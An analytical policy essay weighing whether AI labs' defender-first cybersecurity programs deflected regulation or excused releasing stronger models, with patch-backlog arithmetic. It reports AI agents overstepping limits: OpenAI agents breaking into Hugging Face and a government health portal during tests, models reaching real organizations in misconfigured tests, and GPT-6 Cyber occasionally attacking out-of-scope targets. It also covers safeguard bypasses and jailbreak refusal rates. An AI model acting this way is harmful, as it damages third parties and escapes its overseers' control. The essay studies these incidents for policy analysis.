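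The gap was real, but practitioners were also divided. Schneier, who thought Glasswing was a publicity exercise, helped write guidance telling organizations to prepare for large numbers of attackers able to do far more than their own skills would allow. Officials also had evidence from outside Anthropic. CyberScoop reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had found that Mythos raised what non-experts and apprentice-level users could achieve. On May 11, Google announced that a major cybercrime group had used AI to discover a previously unknown flaw and was planning to exploit it on a large scale, according to Carrier Management (2026). The reassuring assessments date from May, before about 700 of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. The break-in made the officials' worry look less naive, though it doesn't refute Evans, who was discussing what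 criminals could do with a model like Mythos.

To blame the alarm on marketing, a critic would have to show that officials relied on claims outsiders couldn't check. In at least one case, an official did. Trahan said in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that Mythos had proved capable of identifying thousands of vulnerabilities across major operating systems. Anthropic made a similar claim at the launch, when VulnCheck could find only one CVE attributed to Glasswing. The institute's tests would have been a sounder basis for the same concern.

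### A voluntary order built around trusted partners

On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order on AI and security. AI Central's *Free to Build* describes it as "reportedly prompted in part" by Mythos, and the public evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim. Under the order, a developer can choose to give the government access to a model with advanced cyber abilities for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide which models qualify.

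If cyber programs serve to deflect regulation, we would expect the developers that run them to have used them to get a weak order. The order is weak, since its text rules out any mandatory license. But the people who reportedly stopped an earlier version were Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had already invited executives to a signing ceremony in May when an overnight pressure campaign led Trump to cancel it. Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted", which is an argument that the danger was exaggerated, not that Glasswing had already dealt with it.

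The campaign also changed the order less than it seems to have. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's comparison of the two versions, found them substantially the same apart from the review period, which fell from 90 days to 30. Some industry officials had wanted 14. The May draft had already excluded mandatory licensing, so the administration had dropped the idea of drug-style approval before the overnight campaign. If a developer argued that voluntary programs made a license unnecessary, it probably did so while officials were writing that draft.

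In some ways, the order looks more like capture. Its staged release, with trusted partners getting access before the public, resembles what Anthropic and OpenAI were already doing. The order also directs officials to expand access to AI security tools for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, and to find out whether federal grants could pay for AI that detects vulnerabilities. Both steps would benefit developers that sell cyber products. But a government that wanted to reduce the risk would also have good reason to do all this, and small security companies could apply for the same money.

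The order also reduces developers' control over who their trusted partners are, since they are supposed to choose them together with the government. BGR lists this among the provisions that industry disliked. Anthropic picked its first Glasswing partners itself, but by October it was vetting applicants for its top tier with the government. The order and the programs may have influenced each other.

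### When the government turned on Anthropic

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that led Anthropic to pause Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter cited the danger that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models.

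This is hard to reconcile with deflection. Two months of Glasswing had not persuaded the government that Anthropic could manage the risk alone, and the company temporarily lost its newest products. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. An Amazon spokesperson said that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks but declined to discuss the details. If Amazon did warn the government, it did so even though its cloud division was a Glasswing launch partner.

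Alarm explains the episode better, though the alarm was about a specific weakness in a released model as well as April's publicity. A company could hardly have planned on its customers losing access for two and a half weeks, even if a government ban was excellent advertising for a powerful model.

How the Commerce Department chose who regained access could still be evidence of capture. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the department authorized release to specific trusted partners. The department ended the restrictions altogether on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026). If it restored access to Glasswing members and turned away similar companies outside the program, membership brought a regulatory advantage. If it chose partners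 by their need for the model, any overlap with Glasswing would be unsurprising, because Anthropic had also looked for organizations that run critical systems.

### What Anthropic asked for

Anthropic wanted regulation before Glasswing existed. In June 2025 Amodei urged lawmakers to write transparency rules and opposed a ten-year freeze on state AI laws, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. The accusation of regulatory capture also predates the program. *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI* reports that a draft order from late 2025 blamed a "fear-based regulatory capture strategy" for laws such as California's. To show that Glasswing influenced regulation, a critic would need evidence that Anthropic's requests, or officials' willingness to grant them, changed after April.

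Anthropic's requests became more detailed. After the June shutdown, the company said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts". Also in June, it began promoting a policy framework to federal and state lawmakers. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says that in October Politico published a confidential draft bill Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, and that the company confirmed the bill represented the framework's proposals.

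The draft is better evidence of what Anthropic wanted than its public essays, because the company wrote it for lawmakers rather than the public. It would require outside evaluators to assess frontier developers (those with the most advanced models). The developers could pay these evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm above SB 53's thresholds ($1 billion in damage, or 50 people killed or seriously injured). Even then, the Commerce Department would have to convince a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

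Safety advocates were furious. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan had introduced in July after revising their earlier proposal. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves, while the FRONTIER Act would set standards and license them. Anthropic's draft would require the court to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer, its users and the public, but not how failing to block it might harm people. It would also override the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois and give Commerce no power to set stricter standards later.

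Suppose Commerce learned that a model could help an attacker shut down a hospital network, causing $300 million in damage. Under the draft, that would not be enough to block the model unless more than 50 people were also likely to die or be seriously injured. Two such attacks by different criminals might not be enough either, depending on how a court defined a single risk.

Some of this looks like an attempt to deflect regulation, since a weak federal law would replace state laws and make stronger rules harder to pass. But events in June suggest another motive. The Commerce Department had just shut down Anthropic's best models without going to court, and the draft would prevent a repeat. Hashim quotes Zvi Mowshowitz's judgment that Anthropic worried more about the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than about the government's ability to enforce rules against everyone. If he is right,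 the bill would serve Anthropic's interests, but the motive would come from the government's reaction to the models, not from a plan behind Glasswing.

Anthropic's defenders can point out that the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in places. Hashim credits it with good provisions on developers' own security, models that escape control and AI that automates AI research. Anthropic also didn't simply reverse its 2025 position, because the freeze proposed then would have replaced state laws with almost nothing. The company has promised to rewrite the language that overrides state laws, after its head of federal affairs called that language "not precise enough". Readers can judge from the rewritten text whether imprecision was really the problem.

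### Amodei's proposal and Sacks's reply

On November 30 Amodei asked Congress for much more, including mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators who work inside the labs. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could have the power to block training as well as releases. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," he wrote, as quoted in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

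A developer using Glasswing to show that voluntary action was enough would have little reason to write that sentence. It counts against simple deflection, though less so when a law is unlikely to pass, because supporting it then carries little risk. Suppose a law would cost a developer $200 million, and its chief executive's support makes the law one and a half times as likely to pass. If the chance is only 2%, support raises it to 3% and costs the developer an expected $2 million. If the chance is 30%, support raises it to 45% and costs an expected $30 million. Amodei had called for oversight in September, when neither Trump nor Congress was in a hurry to act. By November, Democrats had won both houses, so his support carried more risk, though less than if the president had wanted such a law.

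Sacks, now co-chair of the president's science and technology council, replied that the plan was obvious "regulatory capture". He argued that assessments and audits have fixed costs, which large labs can spread over a single family of models but which would crush companies making many small, specialized ones. The arithmetic partly supports him. If compliance cost $20 million a year, that would be about 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate and half the revenue of a startup with $40 million in sales.

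Whether the startup would have to pay depends on the law's thresholds. California reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. For a company just above that threshold, the invented $20 million would be about 4% of revenue, a burden but probably not a fatal one. Sacks had raised the same issue about Anthropic's October draft, which treats models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations as frontier models. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his prediction that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". California's computing threshold is 10^26, ten times higher. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold does catch smaller companies, unless the law also exempts them by revenue or lets an agency raise the threshold.

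Sacks is a venture capitalist with a stake in how startups fare, and he had helped to delay the May order. His argument should face the same test as Amodei's. He predicts who would bear the burden of a rule, so anyone can check his argument against the text of a bill without knowing what either man wants. The argument fits some of Amodei's proposals better than others. It fits a mandatory wait poorly, because a wait would hurt the fastest developer most. Suppose one company uses a new model to build its successor every four months and a slower rival does so every eight. A three-month wait would lengthen these cycles to seven and eleven months, so the leader would be about 1.6 times as fast as its rival instead of twice as fast. A company designing rules to protect its lead would be unlikely to choose a mandatory wait unless it expected rivals to overtake it soon.

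Hashim thought the October draft was too weak, and Sacks thought it was too broad. They could both be right, because a law could require little of large developers and still cover too many small ones. We would expect that combination from regulatory capture, so the opposing complaints are not good evidence that Anthropic found a reasonable middle. A bill could fix either problem without making the other worse, because setting a low threshold for joining the system and requiring strict, licensed audits of the largest companies are separate choices.

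So far, Anthropic has had little success getting its proposals adopted. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" outside the company. In October, *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) had reported that Washington was losing patience with AI leaders and increasingly saw them as a political liability. The cyber programs had won little goodwill there, if that was their purpose.

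### OpenAI, Google and their partners

OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day as Amodei's. In it, co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for shared limits on how far AI's intelligence may exceed people's, with labs proving that their safeguards work before crossing each threshold. This would restrict OpenAI's main business, so it isn't what we'd expect from a company trying to deflect regulation. But how much it counts against deflection depends on who would check the proof. If a regulator did, OpenAI would be accepting an outside veto. If the labs checked one another, the plan would be closer to the private club that Glasswing's critics feared.

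OpenAI also had a reason to sound cooperative that was unrelated to Daybreak. Its agents had attacked Hugging Face that summer, and LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* reports that the company later admitted the agents had also broken into a nonpublic Australian government health portal. OpenAI's comments on trusted partners would be a better test of whether it uses its cyber program to shape rules. In April it objected to anyone centrally deciding who gets to defend themselves. If it told officials the same thing, it was arguing for a principle that would also help it sign up many more customers than an invitation-only program could.

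Google's position is the vaguest. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact under which people must always control AI, and said he looked forward to helping governments "get this balance right". Almost any law could fit that statement, so we can't tell from it whether Google wants strict rules, lenient ones or none. Critics who quote Anthropic's leaked bill have no comparable document from Google or OpenAI. Anthropic's draft may be unusually self-serving, or the other companies may have similar drafts that haven't leaked.

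Mustafa Suleyman, AI chief at Microsoft, a Glasswing launch partner, said there was "no path forward without regulation". Such public statements are weak evidence, though. Musk, for example, reportedly pressed Trump to drop a voluntary order in May, then backed the direction of Amodei's call for oversight in September.

That same month, the labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. The accord is a more obvious tool for deflecting regulation than a program that finds software flaws, because it directly covers the conduct a law would regulate. Critics can test this by watching whether opponents of the next federal bill cite the accord as a reason to vote no, and whether its signatories correct them.

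### Why the order of events doesn't show cause

By December, Congress had passed no new frontier AI law, but states and existing agencies had acted. New York enacted its RAISE Act in December 2025, before Glasswing, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois followed in July 2026 with the first state law to require independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Bullock writes that the Illinois law's transparency rules are substantially the same as California's. Because Illinois lawmakers could draw on both California's and New York's laws, the timing alone doesn't show that Glasswing influenced them.

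The Illinois law counts against a broad claim that the cyber programs deflect regulation, since the state went further than earlier states had while the programs were getting a great deal of attention. Bullock worries that auditors may compete to be undemanding, because developers pay their own auditors and the state has no explicit power to write detailed standards. Large companies could benefit from undemanding audits without having influenced the law.

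The most direct government actions against the developers followed other events. CBS News reported in October that the Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy in a consumer-protection investigation. On November 16 California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. OpenAI's promise of $1 billion for Daybreak two months earlier didn't prevent the suit. But an attack on another company is serious enough that California might have sued whatever OpenAI had done for defenders, so Daybreak could still have influenced milder decisions.

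Supporters of federal legislation also cite these incidents. In an endorsement of the FRONTIER Act collected by Capitol Releases, the group Secure AI Now refers to OpenAI and Hugging Face as a reason to act. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that voters showed their unhappiness about AI in the midterm elections and that Democratic leaders wanted a bill. If Congress passes one in 2027, it will follow Glasswing, the incidents, the elections and years of work by advocates.

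Comparing AI bills on cyberattacks with AI bills on another subject could remove some of this confusion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that state lawmakers introduced 20 cyberattack bills in the three months before April 7 and 60 in the three months after, while child safety bills rose from 100 to 150. General interest in AI would explain an increase of about half, from 20 cyberattack bills to 30. The other 30 would need a more specific explanation. Stopping the count in early July would also exclude the Hugging Face attack, though not Google's May report about criminals.

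Even that comparison couldn't show whether officials reacted to the model's abilities, the publicity or the program, because Anthropic announced Mythos and Glasswing on the same day. OpenAI began giving vetted defenders special access in February, without announcing a model too dangerous to sell, and Bullock dates the change in Washington to April. This suggests that OpenAI's program by itself didn't alarm officials. But this is only one comparison, and OpenAI's program was smaller and quieter in other ways too.

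### Documents that would settle the matter

A few documents would tell us more than another year of public statements:

- **Drafts of the executive order from early May, with companies' comments.** These would show who argued against a mandatory license, who wanted a 14-day review, and whether anyone cited a cyber program as the reason.
- **The names of the trusted partners that Commerce cleared in June, and of those it refused.** Favoring Glasswing members over outsiders with similar needs would be good evidence of capture.
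- **The framework that officials wrote under the order.** Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted in October that the administration had not released it. It could reveal whether running a defender program earns a developer quicker or lighter review.
- **Anthropic's briefing materials from April 7 and afterward.** A briefing that described the danger and its limits would look different from one that ended with a request for a particular rule.
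- **Each version of Anthropic's bill, and any that OpenAI or Google has circulated.** Readers could see whether thresholds, audit standards and limits on state laws moved in the developer's favor.
- **Testimony, consultation responses and emails to officials.** Lobbying disclosures are a useful place to start, but they mostly list bills, issues and spending, not the arguments a company made.

Journalists can request some of the government's records, though officials may withhold classified or commercially sensitive parts. Without waiting for such requests, each developer could publish its own proposals and the dates of its meetings with officials, and say whether it had offered its cyber program as a reason to accept, change or reject a rule.

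## Testing whether a program justifies releasing a stronger model

Critics also suspect that defender-first programs are an excuse to release stronger models. To judge this, we need to know how many flaws people had fixed by the release date, and whether the developer would have delayed the release if that number had been lower.

### The head-start argument

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI gives defenders an advantage that may not last. The case for releasing a powerful model after such a period has five steps:

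1. Defenders get the model while attackers have nothing equivalent.
2. Defenders find the flaws that attackers would later find.
3. Maintainers fix those flaws, and users install the fixes.
4. Attackers get an equivalent model, from this developer or another.
5. By then, so few useful flaws remain that a general release adds little danger.

This works only if the early period is itself safe, and trustworthy users don't guarantee that. Anthropic disclosed in July that three of its models had reached real organizations during badly configured security tests, according to The Next Web. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face the same month, also during a test. No outside attacker had obtained the model in either case.

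The fixes also have to reach users quickly, because a published patch shows attackers where the flaw was, and strong models help them exploit it faster. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Cyber, a security model it released in November, reproduced 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities and built working exploits for 948 of them, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). An earlier OpenAI model built exploits for 166. Releasing a patch may therefore put people who haven't installed it in more danger than before.

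Fixing some of the flaws may also help less than one would expect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the picture library has five flaws that would each let an attacker take over a computer, and that an attacker with a good model has a 50% chance of finding each one. The attacker then has a 97% chance of finding at least one. If the maintainer fixes one flaw, the chance is still 94%, and fixing four lowers it to 50%.

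A stronger model may find flaws that an earlier one missed. If maintainers fixed everything Mythos Preview had found, that would be a good reason to release Mythos Preview, but a weaker reason to release its successors.

The argument is a pretext if the developer would have released the model on the same date regardless of what defenders had achieved. Outsiders can look for release conditions that the developer wrote after it decided, or for release dates that follow competitors' launches. They can also check whether the number of fixes affected the decision.

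### A four-year backlog and a seven-month lead

By November 2, Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings in 680 open-source projects, and maintainers had patched 629, leaving 4,458 unpatched. The dashboard's August 26 update had shown 421 patches, so maintainers patched 208 more in 68 days, or about three a day. At that pace, they would need about four years to patch the rest, even if Anthropic sent no more reports.

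Epoch AI estimated in October that open-weight models trail the leading models by six to seven months in cyber capability. Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards, so this lag is roughly how long defenders' head start lasts. In seven months at the current pace, maintainers would patch about 650 more findings, or 15% of the backlog. They would have to patch about seven times as fast to clear the backlog in that time.

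Much of the head start may already be over. Seven months after the announcement of Mythos Preview was early November, about when Anthropic published these figures. But the average lag may be too short for Mythos, because Epoch AI had placed it about seven months ahead of the trend. Adding those seven months would extend the head start to roughly the end of May 2027. By then, maintainers would have patched about a quarter of the reports. Anthropic estimated in June that many companies would match Mythos within 6 to 12 months, which means between December 2026 and June 2027.

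The four-year estimate is probably too long. Maintainers sometimes ship a fix without an advisory, which Anthropic may miss. Anthropic also removed duplicates from its counts in the fall. If it removed some from the patched total, the increase of 208 is too low, because the August figure still included them. And some reports will never lead to a patch, because they are wrong or the maintainer doesn't consider the problem worth fixing. The table shows how much such corrections could matter, using guesses chosen to favor Anthropic.

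| Assumption | Time to clear the backlog |
|---|---|
| The published figures are right as they stand | 4 years |
| 80 of August's 421 patches were duplicates that Anthropic later removed | 2.9 years |
| Half of the remaining reports will never need a patch | 2 years |
| Both of these corrections apply | 17 months |
| Both apply, and maintainers patch twice as fast | Almost 9 months |

Even with these allowances, the backlog would outlast a seven-month head start. Faster patching is plausible, since more than half of the reports were probably less than two months old in November. Some companies have already sped up. Anthropic reported in May that one Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. But those companies pay their engineers, so projects that rely on unpaid maintainers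 may not speed up as much.

The four-year estimate is too short because it also leaves out new reports, which arrived more than ten times as fast as patches in September and October. Nor does it include the flaws that Anthropic has confirmed but not yet reported, or the time users need to install each fix.

Severity could matter more than any of this, because thousands of minor flaws can wait without much harm if maintainers fix the dangerous ones first. They do seem to be doing so, since in May they had patched a larger share of the serious flaws than of all reports. Readers can filter the dashboard by severity, so anyone who saves the figures at each update can repeat the calculation for critical flaws alone.

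The calculation also leaves out the partners' own products, where the share of flaws fixed may be much larger. On the public evidence, the head start has made some important software safer, but most of the reported flaws would still be unfixed when attackers caught up.

### Anthropic's condition for release

In May, as in its April announcement, Anthropic made better safeguards the condition for a general release. It looked forward to that release once it had developed "the far stronger safeguards we need". It never promised to wait for patches, and it set no target for how many flaws maintainers should fix first.

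Anthropic stated its condition before the release, but the condition was too vague for outsiders to check because Anthropic didn't name a test that the safeguards had to pass or a score they had to reach.

On the day of the May update, 1,499 reported findings had no patch. Anthropic released Fable 5 just 18 days later. When it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, the latest count of unpatched findings was 4,458, almost three times as many. If fixes had determined the release dates, we would expect Anthropic to have explained why a growing backlog was acceptable, but it relied on its safeguards instead.

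Its first judgment that those safeguards were strong enough for the release looks poor, given the reported bypass that led to the export controls in June. However, a bypass doesn't necessarily expose everything a model can do, and the public doesn't know how much this one exposed.

Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model. Fable 5.2 has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to everyone, while organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2. Defenders got Mythos Preview in April, two months before the public could use a related model. Both 5.2 versions came out on the same day in November, so approved defenders got fewer restrictions but no early access.

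That can still give defenders a head start over attackers, but only until someone gets around Fable's safeguards or an open-weight model catches up. An image library's maintainer who had unrestricted access in November would not have had months to fix flaws before the public release, and would have had to rely on the safeguards from the first day.

The November release came four days after OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, but this is only weak evidence that competition determined the date. If a rival released something important every 60 days, a launch on a random date would fall within a week of one of those releases about 23% of the time. Internal plans showing that Anthropic moved its date after learning of OpenAI's would be much stronger evidence.

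### How OpenAI's rules allowed a Critical model

OpenAI's conduct is easier to check because its rules are more detailed. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) distinguishes two levels of dangerous capability. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks. It is Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal.

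OpenAI's framework requires adequate safeguards before the company releases a High model. A Critical model also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In 2025 OpenAI put off defining that standard and wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical.

The rule became relevant on August 7, 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for a coming model, Astra. It also said it was pausing internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls. On August 18, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused some training for two weeks and that its largest planned training run was still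 on hold. It restarted that run on August 28.

On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated GPT-6 Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI released the model broadly two days later, and the company's *Safety overview* (2026) called it the most capable model OpenAI had widely deployed.

As written, the rules allowed this. An internal safety group can recommend releasing a Critical model if it is confident that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI's leadership then decides. But two things are awkward for OpenAI.

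After the two-week pause, OpenAI continued smaller-scale work on Astra under stricter rules while it strengthened its controls, rather than halting all work. OpenAI could reply that it hadn't yet rated the model Critical, and that by the time it did, the safeguards were in place. That reply is consistent with the text, but much depends on OpenAI's own judgment, because the company decides when a model becomes Critical, what the Critical standard is, and whether its safeguards meet it.

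OpenAI also doesn't seem to have finished the framework update it had expected to make before the release. It was still rewriting the framework in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and the September announcements mention no new version. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework for its training-safety practices as unfinished. OpenAI may not have broken its word, since it said it expected to make the update but didn't promise to. But it did release its first Critical model after saying it needed an approach that went beyond its existing rules.

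The delays are still evidence in OpenAI's favor, because a developer that meant to release on schedule regardless would have had little reason to hold up its largest training run. OpenAI also estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored. But OpenAI had just suffered an embarrassing break-in by its own agents, and might have tightened security even without the framework.

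OpenAI's framework also covers only severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If criminals used a model to attack 20 hospitals and caused $500 million in damage, it would be a disaster for the hospitals but far below that threshold. A release can therefore satisfy the framework and still increase ordinary crime, which is most of what patching image libraries and file servers is meant to prevent.

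### What defender access contributed

OpenAI used its defensive work to support the release of Astra. In the September 1 announcement, it called helping defenders find and fix vulnerabilities "a central pillar of our safety approach". It announced the $1 billion expansion of Daybreak on September 3, the day it released Astra. This fits the critics' prediction that a developer would present a defensive program alongside a risky release. But OpenAI didn't say how many vulnerabilities had to be fixed before it would release Astra, and it gave no figure showing that Daybreak had made Astra safe to release.

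The order of access fits the head-start argument even less well. A small group of testers got access to Astra's most advanced security uses first. Most Daybreak members had to wait until after the launch, so the public had the safeguarded model while many approved defenders were still waiting for the less restricted version. GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI built on Astra for security work, came out two months after the public release.

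The case for release therefore depended on how well the safeguards held. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but attackers can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, an attacker who made eight would have about an even chance of at least one success. A refusal rate above 90% therefore doesn't by itself keep a capability away from attackers. This calculation isn't an estimate of the true risk, because real attempts aren't independent and OpenAI has other defenses, including monitoring and stricter limits for suspicious accounts.

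Choosing the users matters more with GPT-6 Cyber. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI first limited the model to a few approved customers because of the danger of misuse. OpenAI rated the model Critical and plans to extend it to everyone in Daybreak Red, its tier for advanced security work. The framework allows this approach in principle, since it lists "trust-based access" as a possible safeguard, which requires OpenAI to show that the people who get the model won't use it to cause severe harm.

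Defender access mattered in the GPT-6 Cyber decision as a way to keep the model from attackers. The framework doesn't require those defenders to have fixed anything beforehand.

Vetting users also can't stop a model from exceeding its instructions. OpenAI tested whether GPT-6 Cyber would attack services outside its assigned target. Bot Mutiny reports that the model avoided doing so in 99.93% of cases without its extra safety instructions and in all cases with them. A rate of 99.93% means about seven violations in 10,000 cases, which would matter to a company running thousands of agents. The perfect result with the extra instructions is reassuring, but OpenAI ran the test itself, and in the Hugging Face break-in, agents found a route that their testers hadn't expected.

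OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated high severity, and that Mozilla began fixing them soon afterward. If the published fixes confirm this, the restricted release helped Firefox's users, and that benefit helps justify giving the model to defenders. It wouldn't justify a later release to the general public, because that depends on what attackers could do with the model against unpatched software.

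Developers don't always decide on a staged release alone. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request, according to the model's system card. If officials set the order of access, outsiders should ask both them and the company what had to happen before the wider release.

### The cost of holding back

Withholding a model can hurt defenders too. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged its limits on Astra would stop some businesses and government agencies from doing legitimate work on their own security. If a rival released an equivalent model without such limits, attackers would have the capability anyway.

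Suppose, with invented numbers, that a general release would let attackers do an extra $10 million of damage a month and help defenders prevent $6 million. Until attackers have an equivalent model, releasing this one would cost the public $4 million a month. Once they have one, the release gives them nothing new, and each month of delay costs defenders $6 million. The best time to release is therefore the day attackers get an equivalent, or earlier if defenders have already fixed enough flaws to bring the extra damage below $6 million a month.

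In this example, fixes can justify an earlier release, but a backlog of unfixed flaws isn't a reason to wait forever. The four-year estimate therefore doesn't justify keeping Mythos restricted until 2030. But a developer that releases it sooner needs a justification other than that defenders have used their head start to fix most of the flaws.

A developer can point to rivals to justify releasing a stronger model, but this argument is easy to abuse. If Anthropic and OpenAI each release early because they expect the other to, both may release sooner than either would have chosen alone. A release can also help rivals catch up, because they can train their own models on the released model's answers, a technique called distillation. OpenAI's *Security* page lists a September post about disrupting a coordinated distillation campaign.

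OpenAI's framework sets conditions meant to limit the abuse. OpenAI may weaken its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones, but it must first rigorously confirm this. It must also find that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The September announcements don't mention using this clause, so OpenAI justified Astra's release by its own safeguards rather than a competitor's conduct.

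A developer can also share a model's findings and patches without releasing the model, as Anthropic has done with Mythos 5 since August. Many companies need nothing more. As this kind of access widens, it becomes harder to argue that defenders need a general release, though researchers who have to test unusual attacks will still need the model itself.

A developer could link its releases to defenders' progress by publishing a rule in advance. For example, it could promise not to offer a model to the public until maintainers had patched 80% of the critical flaws on a fixed list covering 100 widely used projects, or until an outside institute found that an open-weight model could match it. Fixing the list would keep the developer from raising the percentage by reporting fewer flaws, and the second condition would keep it from having to wait after attackers had caught up. Outsiders could check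 whether the developer followed the rule, which would sometimes force it to delay a release.

### What the rise in attacks can show

Attacks have risen, as they might if developers had released powerful models too early. CyberScoop reported in November that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, a daily rate about eight times that of the spring, according to Nippon.com. On December 5 the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure since at least October, Newsweek reported.

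The British figures don't show a link to Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3. The British agency said attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. Open models would have improved without Astra. The resold access is more worrying for developers because it means some people get around account checks, but the agency didn't say the attackers were using Astra or Fable.

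The Japanese figures have a different weakness. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the regulator counts reports, and one attack on a shared supplier can lead many companies to file them. A sudden increase in reports may therefore overstate the number of separate attacks.

The reports also don't show that defender programs failed. The British agency found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind, and it thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. If so, many of the victims needed better passwords or existing updates more than they needed Mythos to find another flaw, and a program could have fixed thousands of obscure bugs without preventing these attacks. Attacks might also have risen faster without the programs, but nobody has a comparison group to test this.

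For each serious attack, investigators could record which model the attackers used, how they got access to it, and whether they exploited a previously reported flaw. Attacks through Fable or Astra would be evidence that the safeguards had failed. If attackers instead used open models to exploit reported flaws that had gone unpatched for months, that would show that the head start had ended before maintainers could use it.
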